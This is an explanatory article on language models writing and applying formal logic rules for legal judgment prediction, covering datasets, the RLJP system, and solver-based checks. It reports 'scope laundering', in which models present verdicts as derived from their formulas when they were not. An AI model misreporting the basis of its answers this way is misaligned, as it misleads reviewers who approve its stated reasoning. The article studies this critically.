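# Logic Rules as an Intermediate Step in Language Models' High-Stakes Decisions: Legal Judgment Prediction and Related Uses

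## What are these rules, and where do they stand between the model and the decision?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Given the facts of a case, it can output a decision directly, such as "theft" or "twelve months". Researchers have also tried adding an intermediate step, in which the model works with formal if-then rules that a person can read and a program can process. The decision comes only after the rules are written out. Researchers have used such rules for tax law and contracts, but most of the experiments concern court judgments, where the terms are easiest to learn.

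### Predicting a judgment

In legal judgment prediction, a program is given the facts of a case and has to predict the court's decision. For criminal cases, the decision usually has three parts: the law article that applies, the charge and the prison term. The standard example is the Chinese dataset described in *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). The team started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from the public website of China's Supreme People's Court and kept only the judgments. These follow a fixed layout, so the team could use the facts section as input and extract the three parts of the decision from the result section. The paper's sample entry lists article 234 of the Criminal Law, a charge of intentional injury and a term of 12 months for a defendant named Hu.

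CAIL2018 excludes cases with several defendants, charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases, and the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which belong to no particular charge. That leaves 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. The input is also simpler than a trial because it comes from the judgment itself, written after the court has sifted the evidence and decided what happened. A high score on CAIL2018 therefore means that a program can predict a court's result from that court's finished account of the facts, which is much less than a judge has to do.

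The labels are very uneven. The ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. One model that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2018, a convolutional neural network (a kind of text classifier older than today's language models), named the right charge in 97.6% of cases. But its recall, the share of a charge's cases that it found, averaged 21.4% across all charges because it missed most of the less common ones. Researchers therefore usually report macro-F1 alongside accuracy. This score combines recall with precision (how many of the model's "theft" answers are right, for example) and averages over labels so that rare and common ones count equally.

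Of the three outputs, that model was least accurate on prison terms, at 78.2%, perhaps because a predictor can find the right article and sentencing band and still be years off. Article 264, on theft, for example, has three bands in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The lowest runs up to 3 years, with custody short of prison or a fine alone as alternatives. The middle band, for large amounts or other serious circumstances, runs from 3 to 10 years, and the highest runs from 10 years to life.

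A score "on CAIL2018" can refer to quite different tests. The original competition used 1,710,856 documents for training and tested in two rounds, first on 217,016 documents and then on 35,922 newer ones (*Overview of CAIL2018*, 2018). *RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a subset of 82,138 cases, with 42 charges and ten classes of prison term. CAIL-Long, a later and separate dataset, has roughly equal numbers of civil and criminal cases, over a million of each (*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2022).

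### A theft rule, and a case to try it on

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and how they relate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out its small vocabulary in full. Constants name particular objects, and variables such as x and y stand for any object. A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation, so Takes(x, y) means "x takes y". The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (if … then) build longer statements from shorter ones. The quantifier ∀ means "every", and ∃ means "there is at least one".

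The English *Theft Act 1968* offers a convenient sentence to translate. Under its first section a thief is someone who "dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another", intending to deprive the other of it permanently. As a rule:

∀x ∀y ((Takes(x, y) ∧ BelongsToAnother(x, y) ∧ Dishonest(x, y) ∧ IntendsToDeprive(x, y)) → Theft(x, y))

In words, for every person x and every thing y, if x takes y, y belongs to someone other than x, x is dishonest in taking it, and x intends the owner to lose it for good, then x commits theft of y. The conditions before the arrow are the antecedent, or "if" part, and the conclusion after it is the consequent.

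One rule can feed another. Section 2 of the Act lists beliefs that rule out dishonesty, among them the belief that one has a legal right to the thing and the belief that the owner would consent. That gives a helper rule with an "or" and a "not" in it:

∀x ∀y ((BelievesEntitled(x, y) ∨ BelievesConsent(x, y)) → ¬Dishonest(x, y))

Suppose Mara rides off on a bicycle that Jonas left at a rack outside a library. She knows that it is his and that he would refuse if she asked, and she advertises it for sale that evening. We can test the rule's antecedent with Mara as x and the bicycle as y. She rode off on it, so Takes(mara, bicycle) is true. Jonas owns it, so BelongsToAnother(mara, bicycle) is true. She holds neither of the excusing beliefs, and a court would readily find the act dishonest. The advertisement shows that she means to dispose of the bicycle as if it were hers, which section 6 of the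 Act treats as an intention to deprive. All four conditions hold, so Theft(mara, bicycle) follows.

The result changes if Mara only means to borrow the bicycle. She still takes it without asking and still knows that Jonas would refuse, but she is late for an exam, plans to bring it back, and returns it to the rack two hours later. Under section 6, borrowing counts as an intention to deprive only if its length and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking, and two hours is far too short for that. IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) is therefore false. Because the conditions are joined by "and", one false condition makes the whole antecedent false regardless of the other three, and theft no longer follows from the rule.

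The rule gives one set of conditions that is enough for theft. If those conditions are not met, the rule does not settle whether the act was theft. Concluding "not theft" requires either an "only if" rule or a convention that whatever the rules cannot establish counts as false.

### From hand-written rules to rules a model writes

The best-known early attempt to run a statute as a program already used that convention. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, then a student, turned about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into if-then rules in the summer of 1983, without a lawyer's help. The rules ran in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of such rules and the computer works backwards from a question to the facts it needs. To determine whether someone named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984,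 the system asked the user when and where Peter was born and who his father was. The user could type "why" to see which rule had prompted a question, and "how" to see the steps behind an answer. About 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the complete Act came to about 500 rules. The program left vague terms such as "good character" undefined, and either asked the user about them or made its answer conditional on them. The convention about unproved statements worked for most exceptions but gave the wrong result for foundlings. The Act presumes that an abandoned newborn is a citizen unless someone shows the contrary, and a program that treats "unknown parents" as "parents who do not qualify" gets the opposite result. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* objects that the rules leave out case law and that only courts can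 settle with authority what the vague terms mean. Other projects followed, mostly in Europe, according to *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995). People wrote the rules in all this work, but by 2025 a language model could draft them. In the RLJP system of Zhang and colleagues, a language model writes rules for an article or a charge from the text of the law and a few earlier cases.

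### Who applies the rules

Once a rule exists, a person or a system has to apply it to the case. How they apply it determines what someone can check before the decision is issued.

The simplest way to apply a rule is to give it back to a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the model the facts, the text of the law article and the rule for a candidate label, then tell it to consider step by step whether the case meets the requirements and answer yes or no. Here "checkable before output" means that people can read the rule before the model applies it. A lawyer could compare the theft rule with the statute and add any missing condition before the model sees a case. But the model applies the rule by generating ordinary text, and nothing forces its final "yes" or "no" to follow from the rule.

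A solver removes that freedom because it is a program that can reach an answer only by deriving it from formal rules and facts. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for American tax law. A language model turns a taxpayer's story into Prolog facts, people have coded the statute's rules by hand, and the question "How much tax should Alice pay in 2015?" becomes a query with a blank, which Prolog fills with 14,000. A reviewer can inspect more this way: the rules, the facts the model extracted, and the derivation that connects them to the answer. For the borrowed bicycle, the model would have to list the facts, and if IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) were among them, a reviewer could strike it out before there was any verdict.

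A language model and a solver can reach different verdicts from the same formulas. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement about it, into first-order logic. The task was to decide whether the clause entails the statement (the statement must be true if the clause is), contradicts it, or does neither. Either the model itself or the solver Z3 then gave the verdict from those formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels in 83.0% of cases when it gave the verdict itself and in 74.5% when Z3 did. The other four models also did better than Z3. The models were therefore more accurate than strict reasoning from their own formulas, many of which were incomplete. This makes their answers harder to inspect, because when a model's verdict does not follow from its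 formulas, a reviewer who approved the formulas has not approved the basis of the answer.

An analyst can also derive rules without any statement from the model. The analyst feeds a finished model hundreds of theft stories that differ in one detail at a time, notes where the output changes, and writes down a rule that fits, perhaps that the model outputs "theft" whenever the thing taken is worth more than a certain sum. The rule is written after those outputs, so it cannot serve as a check on them. It can help predict the output in the next case, and a reviewer may well want to see it before the model is put to use, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The rule is evidence of how the model behaves, regardless of what the model writes about itself.

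### Good law, right meaning, actual use

"Correct" can mean any of three things when applied to an intermediate rule, and a rule can be correct in one sense but not in the others.

They may be asking whether the rule is good law. The theft rule above renders an English statute. A Chinese court would instead apply Article 264, which in China Daily's translation covers theft of "a relatively large amount", repeated theft, burglary, and stealing or pickpocketing with a weapon. Its wording does not mention permanently depriving the owner, and stealing one cheap bicycle might not reach the threshold amount. So a rule can be correct in one country and wrong in another, or correct only until the legislature amends the statute. Logic cannot answer three related questions that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates for legal sources in general: whether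 a source is relevant, what legal status it has, and whether it supports the particular proposition.

Or they may be asking about translation fidelity, which is whether the formula means what the text means. The theft rule has a gap here because it uses "takes" where the Act uses "appropriates". Under section 3, a person who came by a thing innocently can appropriate it later by keeping it as an owner would. Suppose a courier leaves Jonas's new bicycle at Mara's door by mistake and she decides a week later to keep it. She never took it in the ordinary sense, so the rule yields no conclusion, although the Act may well make her a thief. The result can therefore be wrong even when the statute is in force and the logic is valid. A program can do some of this checking. The method in *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a source sentence by fixed rules, then has a solver search for a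 situation in which the candidate formula and a reading differ in truth value. If there is none, the two are equivalent and the program certifies the formula. The program may abstain if it cannot analyze the sentence fully or the solver runs out of time.

The remaining question is whether the stated rule determined the model's output, which is called faithfulness. Some systems guarantee faithfulness by design. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, gives the example of ProoFVer, which computes its verdict only from the proof it displays. The same holds for a solver's verdict. There is no such guarantee when a model applies its own rules. In all five of their models, Wang and colleagues found what they call scope laundering, where the model reports a verdict as if it had worked through the formulas, although it has not and the solver's verdict is different. A model could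 likewise state the theft rule correctly, mention that Mara planned to bring the bicycle back, and output "theft" because most of the bicycle cases in its training data ended that way.

Even a solver handles only the final step. The language model still picks the facts, and the derivation doesn't show why it picked them. If the model writes IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) for the two-hour loan, the solver will validly derive a guilty verdict from that false fact.

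## How does a language model write and use rules to predict judgments?

Researchers added formal rules to judgment prediction before language models could write them. In *Judgment Prediction via Injecting Legal Knowledge into Neural Networks*, Gan, Kuang and colleagues (2021) wrote three rules by hand for disputes over private loans in China. They drew the rules mostly from court regulations and used them to correct a neural network's output.

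### Three hand-written rules for loan disputes

The team collected 61,611 loan cases in which a lender makes one or more claims. The program has to predict whether the court will support, partly support or reject each claim. In one example, a lender wants 350,000 yuan back with interest at 2% a month, and the court supports the claim. In another, a lender wants 10,000 yuan back with interest at 3% a month, and the court rejects the claim because the law did not protect interest above four times the market rate for one-year loans. The two texts are nearly the same apart from the numbers, so a network that learns from wording can easily miss the difference.

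The first rule deals with this cap:

(InterestClaim ∧ RateAboveCap) → ¬Supported

Under the second rule, a claim for interest fails if the parties never agreed on a rate and the lender counts the interest from the wrong date. Under the third, a claim for court fees succeeds if the court supports all the lender's other claims, since the losing side pays the fees. The second rule goes further than the article it is based on, which, as Gan and colleagues summarize it, sets out when courts should award late interest, not when they should refuse it. The rule follows from the article only if the article describes the sole situation in which such interest is due.

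A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and a rule that can only be true or false gives it nothing to adjust by degrees. Gan and colleagues therefore gave each condition a value between 0 and 1 and replaced the logical connectives with arithmetic. For n conditions joined by "and", the value of the antecedent is:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − n + 1)

If both conditions have a value of 1, the result is 1. If either is 0, the result is 0, and values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The program multiplies the result by a weight that sets how much the rule counts. It then raises the network's score for "supported", or lowers it if the rule ends in "not supported", and rescales the scores into probabilities.

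A rule of this kind makes some predictions more or less likely, but the program can still predict that a court will award interest above the cap if the network gives that outcome a high enough score. The dataset had no labels for the conditions, so the team used simple heuristics to find them in the text. If the heuristics extract the wrong interest rate, the rule uses that wrong rate.

The rules raised macro-F1 on the test claims only slightly, from 78.1 to 79.3, and micro-F1, which counts every claim equally, from 86.4 to 87.2. When the team trained on only 1% of the data, the rules raised macro-F1 by 2.6 points but lowered micro-F1 by 0.7. The hand-written rules apparently helped most with the rarer outcomes, where the network had few examples to learn from. But there were only three rules, all for one kind of dispute, and CAIL2018 has 202 charges.

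### Drafting a rule from three cases

In RLJP, a 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues, Llama3-chinese (a Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3) drafts each rule, GPT-4o revises it, and Llama3-chinese applies the final version. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones have since outperformed them.

Each rule has the form A → C. The consequent C is a possible outcome: an article, an article with a charge, or an article with a prison term. Rules pair a prison term with an article because each article sets its own sentencing standards. To write the antecedent A, the model reads the text of the law and three earlier cases that ended in outcome C.

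The model then summarizes what Zhang and colleagues call causal factors: the type of offender and victim, the time and place, the act, its consequences and the offender's state of mind. Next, it defines variables, predicates and quantifiers for these factors. Finally, it joins them with "and", "or" and "not" to form the "if" part of the rule, and adds the outcome as the "then" part.

An invented example shows what can go wrong with so few cases. Suppose all three are thefts of phones from cafés, and all three happened after dark. The model might write:

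∀x ∀y ((BelongsToAnother(x, y) ∧ TakesUnnoticed(x, y) ∧ IntendsToKeep(x, y) ∧ AtNight(x, y)) → Theft(x, y))

The first three conditions are reasonable, but the fourth is a coincidence. Because the factors the model must look for include time and place, coincidences like this are a risk, and the system needs a way to remove them.

### Testing and revising the draft

RLJP tests each draft on cases that are easy to confuse. For every case with the right outcome, the program finds the most similar case with a different outcome. It measures similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. For theft, the similar cases might include a robbery in which the offender took the phone by force, or a fraud in which the owner handed it over.

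The language model then takes a quiz on these cases, applying the draft to each one and answering yes or no. The score of the rule is its accuracy on this quiz:

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are thefts that the model accepts as theft, and true negatives (TN) are look-alikes that it rejects. False positives (FP) are look-alikes that it accepts, and false negatives (FN) are thefts that it rejects. If the quiz has ten thefts and ten look-alikes, a model using the draft above might accept six of the thefts, reject four that took place by day, and wrongly accept three robberies. The score is then (6 + 7) / 20, or 0.65.

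GPT-4o reads the reasoning behind the correct answers to note which parts of the rule to keep, and the reasoning behind the wrong answers to note which parts to change. It then combines the notes and rewrites the rule, in this example by dropping AtNight and adding ¬UsesForce. Zhang and colleagues call this Confusion-Aware Contrastive Learning. "Contrastive learning" usually refers to training that changes a network's weights, but RLJP changes only the text of the rule.

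The program keeps every version in a tree, with the first draft as the root and each revision attached to the version it came from. If a revision scores 0.60 and its parent scored 0.65, the next attempt starts from the parent again. The process stops when a version reaches a preset score or the program runs out of rounds.

The loop scores a rule by how well it agrees with past outcomes. The model is given the article throughout the quiz, but no step checks the revised rule against it. If most offenders in the theft cases happened to have earlier convictions and most in the look-alike cases did not, a rule that required an earlier conviction could score higher, even though the law on theft has no such requirement. A high quiz score is therefore a reason to expect good predictions, but a lawyer would still have to read the rule to check that it states the law correctly.

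### From ten candidates to one answer

Trying every rule on every new case would take a long time, so RLJP first uses BERT to pick the ten most probable labels. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train to classify texts. Llama3-chinese then applies each label's rule as it did in the quiz, by reasoning in ordinary text (a chain of thought) without a solver.

When the model answers no to all ten rules on the shortlist, RLJP tries the rules for the remaining labels in random order. The search appears to stop at the first yes. If it does, the same case could get different labels on different runs, because a loosely written rule may come up before the right one. Zhang and colleagues also give no tie-break for a case that meets two rules on the shortlist, so someone who had approved each rule separately would still not know which label RLJP would output.

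When the facts of a case exceed a set length, the model first summarizes them and then applies the rules to the summary. If the summary leaves out that the defendant returned the bicycle, the model can't take that into account when it applies the rules.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested RLJP on two Chinese datasets. They set aside a tenth of their CAIL2018 subset for testing and used the 1,698 cases in CJO22 only for testing. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) introduced both CJO22 and PLJP, the strongest competing method on most measures. PLJP looks up similar earlier cases and uses them directly as references, without turning them into formal rules.

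RLJP had the highest accuracy on all three tasks in both datasets. It got 91.3% of articles, 96.0% of charges and 54.7% of prison terms right on CAIL2018, and 94.6%, 96.1% and 48.5% on CJO22. For articles, it beat D-LADAN, a 2024 neural network built to tell similar articles apart, by only 0.2 points on CAIL2018, and PLJP by only 0.4 points on CJO22. Its largest lead in accuracy was 6.0 points, for prison terms on CAIL2018, but it still got almost half of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges' discretion in sentencing may be part of the reason. They report an average accuracy gain of 1.43 points over the runner-up, although the scores in their tables give an average of about 2 points.

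RLJP's lead is much larger in macro-F1, but there is reason to doubt the comparison. For articles on CAIL2018, RLJP scored 88.3 and the next best system 58.4. However, RLJP's macro-recall for articles is 91.27, exactly the same as its accuracy, and for charges both are 96.00. Recall always equals accuracy when each label is weighted by its number of cases, but in a macro average the two normally differ if some labels are much rarer than others. BERT, for instance, had an accuracy of 82.8% on articles and a macro-recall of 35.9. The RLJP scores may therefore be weighted averages, or they may come from a more even sample of cases, and either would make the 30-point gap an unfair comparison. The CJO22 results, where RLJP leads PLJP on articles by 91.3 to 74.8, do not show the same match between recall and accuracy, so they are better evidence that RLJP handles rare labels well.

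The team ran ablations, removing one part at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent, with BERT's results as a standalone classifier for comparison.

| Version | CAIL2018 article | CAIL2018 charge | CAIL2018 term | CJO22 article | CJO22 charge | CJO22 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLJP | 91.3 | 96.0 | 54.7 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 48.5 |
| Rules never revised | 85.9 | 83.1 | 39.7 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 37.4 |
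| Revised without the contrastive step | 86.6 | 87.9 | 20.8 | 85.0 | 91.8 | 31.5 |
| No rules | 18.9 | 82.4 | 28.1 | 14.3 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| No shortlist | 37.3 | 45.6 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 71.6 | 23.5 |
| BERT alone | 82.8 | 89.1 | 40.0 | 82.6 | 80.5 | 36.8 |

(The charge accuracy of the full system on CJO22 is 96.4 in the paper's ablation results and 96.1 in its main results.)

For charges on CAIL2018, the shortlist mattered much more than the rules. Accuracy fell by about 14 points without the rules and by about 50 without the shortlist. For articles, the rules mattered more. The system found the right article in only 18.9% of cases without the rules, against 37.3% without the shortlist. On CJO22, removing either part left charge accuracy at about 71%. Article accuracy may have dropped so far without the rules because a language model can infer a good deal from the name of a charge, such as "theft",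 but very little from an article number. Llama3-chinese on its own got 22.6% of charges and 2.6% of articles right on CAIL2018.

BERT alone (bottom row) did better than RLJP without rules in every column, and by more than 60 points for articles. Taking BERT's first choice would therefore have been more accurate than having Llama3-chinese choose among BERT's ten candidates without rules. Much of the gain from adding rules came from recovering the accuracy lost in that step. Compared with BERT alone, the full system gained 8.5 points on articles, 6.9 on charges and 14.7 on prison terms on CAIL2018. These are solid improvements, but the gain on articles is much smaller than the ablation alone suggests.

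Without the shortlist of ten candidates, prison-term accuracy on CAIL2018 dropped from 54.7% to 17.5%. The drop is puzzling because both datasets sort prison terms into ten classes, so a shortlist of ten cannot exclude any of them. Either the order of the candidates affects the answer, or the list consists of pairs of an article and a term, of which there are many more than ten. If the order matters, part of the prison-term accuracy comes from BERT's ranking.

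Revising the rules can also make predictions worse. In the version without the contrastive step, the model always revised the latest draft, even if an earlier one had scored better. This improved charge prediction, but prison-term accuracy on CAIL2018 fell to 20.8%, about half that of the unrevised rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting, in which the rules fit particular cases too closely. The same could happen if a lawyer or a model kept changing a rule after each mistake without rechecking older cases.

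Zhang and colleagues also report a large advantage for RLJP on long cases. On the long cases from CAIL2018, it got 91.7% of charges right and PLJP got 40.9%. They take this as a sign that rules help a model concentrate on the facts that matter. The long cases are supposed to be the longest 5% of the dataset, but there are 7,499 of them, or 9%. They are on average four times as long as a typical case in the dataset, and the whole test portion has only about 8,200 cases, so the long set can hardly consist of test cases alone. If the team drew it from the full dataset, about eight in ten of its cases were also in the training portion.

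The long set from CJO22 has 83 cases, and its reported lengths are inconsistent with those of the full dataset. At an average of 10,816 words, these 83 cases would contain more text than all 1,698 cases at the reported overall average of 462. On the long set, RLJP was far better on charges, but PLJP had the higher macro-F1 on articles, 58.9 to 47.6. This evidence is too weak to support a conclusion about complex cases.

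RLJP outputs its reasoning along with each answer, but the experiments measured only whether the answers were right, not whether the rules make that reasoning easier to check. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not sufficiently analyze how interpretable the process and its results are. They also write that human judges must keep the final decision.

### Facts from after the verdict

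Since the facts in these datasets come from finished judgments, the outcome may have shaped how the court described them. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters at the European Court of Human Rights. When that court sends a complaint to the government concerned, it publishes a summary of the facts and its questions to the government, often years before it rules. Many cases therefore have two accounts of the facts, one written before the decision and one from the final judgment.

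The team trained three kinds of program on each account to predict whether the court would find a violation. On 540 cases decided in 2019, the best program reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 with the facts from the judgments and 0.64 with the earlier texts. Scores were also higher with the judgments for cases from 2016, 2017 and 2018, though by less. For 2020 cases, however, scores with the judgments fell to about 0.6, level with the earlier texts. The team looked for an explanation in changes to the cases and the court's practice but found none.

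Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how a court words the facts. Cutting the later texts to the length of the earlier ones did not remove their advantage, so length was not the cause. But the early account gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also includes the government's reply and whatever the court's investigation found. Some of the drop must come from this missing information, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of wording. The team proposes to call prediction from earlier texts "forecasting" and prediction from finished judgments, as in RLJP, "classification".

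*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which uses a Chinese dataset of civil cases, divides a trial into two tasks. The judge first establishes the facts from the evidence, then applies the law to them. In one case, a restaurant tenant submitted documents to show that it had left the premises on 31 May, while the landlord submitted evidence that it was still there on 7 July. The judge found that the tenant had not left before July. Once the "facts" include that finding, it is easy to predict that the tenant owes rent for June. CAIL2018 has no evidence items, so it cannot test the first task, which is often harder.

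Liu and colleagues tested models on 657 cases, giving them either the judge's findings or the parties' claims and evidence. GPT-4o correctly predicted 55.8% of the decisions on individual claims with the judge's findings and 50.7% with the parties' claims and evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, dropped from 56.4% to 50.8%. A weaker model, Llama3.1-Chinese-8B, was right about 40% of the time with either input, perhaps because it made little use of the findings. The real drop may be larger than five points, because the team also took its descriptions of the evidence from published judgments, which are tidier than the files a lawyer has before trial.

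In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a high score can come from wording that hints at the outcome alone. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and discrimination. Their programs predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts that a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. Human readers still found hints of the result in about a quarter of the test claims.

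One of the best programs was a simple classifier that counts three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek picked out 200 of the classifier's 5,000 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". Watson and colleagues then trained a classifier on only those 200 phrases. It scored a macro-F1 of 56.1, against 62.3 for the classifier with all the phrases. Legal experts who read the same summaries and descriptions scored about 51. Because a program with no grasp of employment law can outscore specialists on this test, its scores are hard to read as a measure of legal reasoning.

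In the same study, the classifier still scored 61.6 when the team removed the 200 phrases and trained it again, so the remaining text contained almost as much useful information. But that result depends on how well DeepSeek chose the phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its choices only 53% of the time. One phrase it chose as revealing the outcome was "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a type of claim. Other phrases that do reveal the outcome may have stayed in the text. The study shows that wording can be enough for a high score, but it is less clear how much worse prediction would be if all the revealing phrases were removed.

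Many judgments are public, so a language model may have read a test case, or a commentary on it, during training, a problem Watson and colleagues also raise. CAIL2018 has been available since 2018, well before Llama 3 or GPT-4o. The poor results of Llama3-chinese on its own suggest that it had not memorized the outcomes. But GPT-4o revised the rules, and Zhang and colleagues do not report testing what it had memorized.

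For a system like RLJP, fact descriptions written after the verdict help most with the conditions that the parties would dispute. IntendsToKeep(x, y) is easy to confirm if the judge has already written that the defendant meant to keep the phone. Before the trial, the defendant's intent may be the only thing in dispute. A set of rules could therefore do very well on CAIL2018 and be of little help to a defense lawyer, even if every rule stated the law correctly. Removing outcome-revealing phrases and running the ablations again would show whether the rules depend on them. Testing the rules on documents from pending cases would be harder but more informative. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) takes this approach to prediction in general and represents each case by the sequence of documents that the parties filed and the court issued.

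## What can be checked when a solver applies the rules?

Unlike RLJP, a solver cannot depart from its rules, but its answers also depend on how it treats facts missing from the case file.

### One missing fact, two answers

Take a shortened theft rule, in which every taking counts as dishonest unless the taker believed that the owner would consent. In Prolog it looks like this:

theft(X, Y) :- takes(X, Y), belongs_to_another(X, Y), intends_to_deprive(X, Y), \\+ believes_consent(X, Y).

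The sign ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and "\\+" means "Prolog cannot prove that". Suppose the file shows that Mara took Jonas's bicycle and advertised it for sale, but contains nothing about whether she thought he would agree. To answer the query theft(mara, bicycle), Prolog finds the rule with that conclusion and puts Mara and the bicycle in place of X and Y. It then tries to prove the conditions from left to right. Taking, ownership and intention all match facts in the file. Prolog next tries to prove believes_consent(mara, bicycle), fails, and counts the belief as absent, so the result is theft.

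An SMT solver such as Z3 works differently. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The solver looks for a situation in which a set of formulas would all be true, and it can handle numbers as well as true-or-false statements. If there is such a situation, the formulas are satisfiable. To find out whether a conclusion H follows from premises P, Wang and colleagues run two tests in their work on contracts:

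- P entails H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false.
- P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.

If both combinations are satisfiable, H is undetermined.

In Mara's case, P contains the known facts and the theft rule, and H is Theft(mara, bicycle). The rule is now written with "if and only if" so that it also specifies when a taking is not theft. Z3 can satisfy P ∧ ¬H by making it true that Mara believed Jonas would consent, and P ∧ H by making it false, so theft is undetermined.

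| What the file shows about Mara's belief | Prolog | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|
| She knew Jonas would refuse | Theft | Theft follows |
| She believed he would consent | Not theft | Theft is ruled out |
| Nothing | Theft | Undetermined |

This Prolog program gives the same result whether the file shows that Mara knew Jonas would refuse or has nothing on the point, because in both cases the file contains no believes_consent fact. The wording of the rule therefore determines who benefits from missing evidence. If the rule required proof that the taker knew the owner would refuse, missing evidence on that point would clear Mara. That wording suits a criminal trial better, since the prosecution has to prove dishonesty.

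Prolog's convention of treating whatever it cannot prove as false saves work, because nobody has to list everything that did not happen. An SMT solver needs an explicit yes or no for every exception in a rule, or the result may stay undetermined. Strict entailment also leaves out many inferences that lawyers would accept. When Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 contract examples by this standard, 89 changed from a definite label to undetermined. The solver may also run out of time, which *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) records separately as "unknown".

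### Checks before the decision

The most basic check is whether the program runs. A model might define Takes as a relation between a person and a thing, then write Takes(mara) without naming the bicycle she took. Wang and colleagues returned such errors to the model that had made them, up to three times. After that, the share of programs still invalid was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, 15.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include programs that ran but had contradictory premises.

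Contradictory premises are dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. If the premises P cannot all be true, then P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable for every conclusion H, and a system that runs only the entailment test will report theft without flagging the contradiction. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that tests a model's draft rules for satisfiability. If the rules fail, the system gives the model a minimal set of conflicting statements to revise.

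The rules need to be tested both on their own and with the facts of a case. Suppose that under one rule every taking without consent is theft, and under another no taking is theft if the taker returns the thing within a day. The rules are satisfiable together as long as nobody takes something without consent and returns it within a day, so the conflict appears only with a case like Mara's two-hour loan. The financial-law system in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) therefore tests the law alone and then with the facts of a case. The second test should produce a contradiction, since the system's cases are meant to be violations, and if Z3 finds none, the system rewrites the formulas until one appears. That may be a sensible way to debug an encoding on cases that are known violations, but in an open case it would amount to assuming guilt.

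Rules can also be consistent but useless. A theft rule that required a value both above 5,000 yuan and below 1,000 yuan would never apply. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system that looks for rules that can never apply and for overly broad ones, then tests the rules on known cases to see whether the expected legal articles apply.

LexGuard also links every fact it extracts to a passage of the case. In Mara's case, IntendsToDeprive(mara, bicycle) would point to the sentence about the advertisement. A program can confirm that the passage exists and flag any condition that has no passage. A person or another model has to answer the legal question of whether the advertisement shows an intention to deprive.

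A solver can also check whether the decision follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the entailment test to every step of a model's written reasoning. In its example, a child qualifies for a benefit if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" follows once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the claim "at most 15" would contradict this premise, but this confuses a claim that does not follow with one that is false. Someone who is at most 18 may be 12 or 17, so the claim is undetermined.

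When a step does not follow, VeriCoT has a language model propose premises, from the documents or from common sense, that would make it follow. Almost any step will pass if the right premise can be added, so passing means little unless the added premises are acceptable. Feng and colleagues have another language model judge whether they are. On questions about American tax law, that model accepted 93.5% of the premises drawn from the source text and 83.9% of the common-sense ones.

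If any check fails, the system can abstain, though this may happen often. On the same tax questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 15.2% of the reasoning chains passed at every step, and without the added premises only 0.6% did. The final answer was right in 87.0% of the chains that passed, compared with 80.0% of all chains. A system that released only verified answers would thus leave about 85 of every 100 questions to people, and the answers it did release would be 7 points more accurate. (More generally, Kordjamshidi and colleagues find that systems with solvers do not clearly beat strong models working alone on these tax cases.)

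VERGE abstains less because it sends vague or common-sense claims to a panel of language models instead of the solver. It also sends a claim to the panel when the claim's formula fails for technical reasons. A claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it and 0.9 if the panel supports it. An answer as a whole needs only 0.75, but its claims must be consistent with one another. VERGE can therefore accept an answer without proving any part of it. A reviewer would need to see which claims the solver proved and which only the panel supported.

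### Questions for a lawyer

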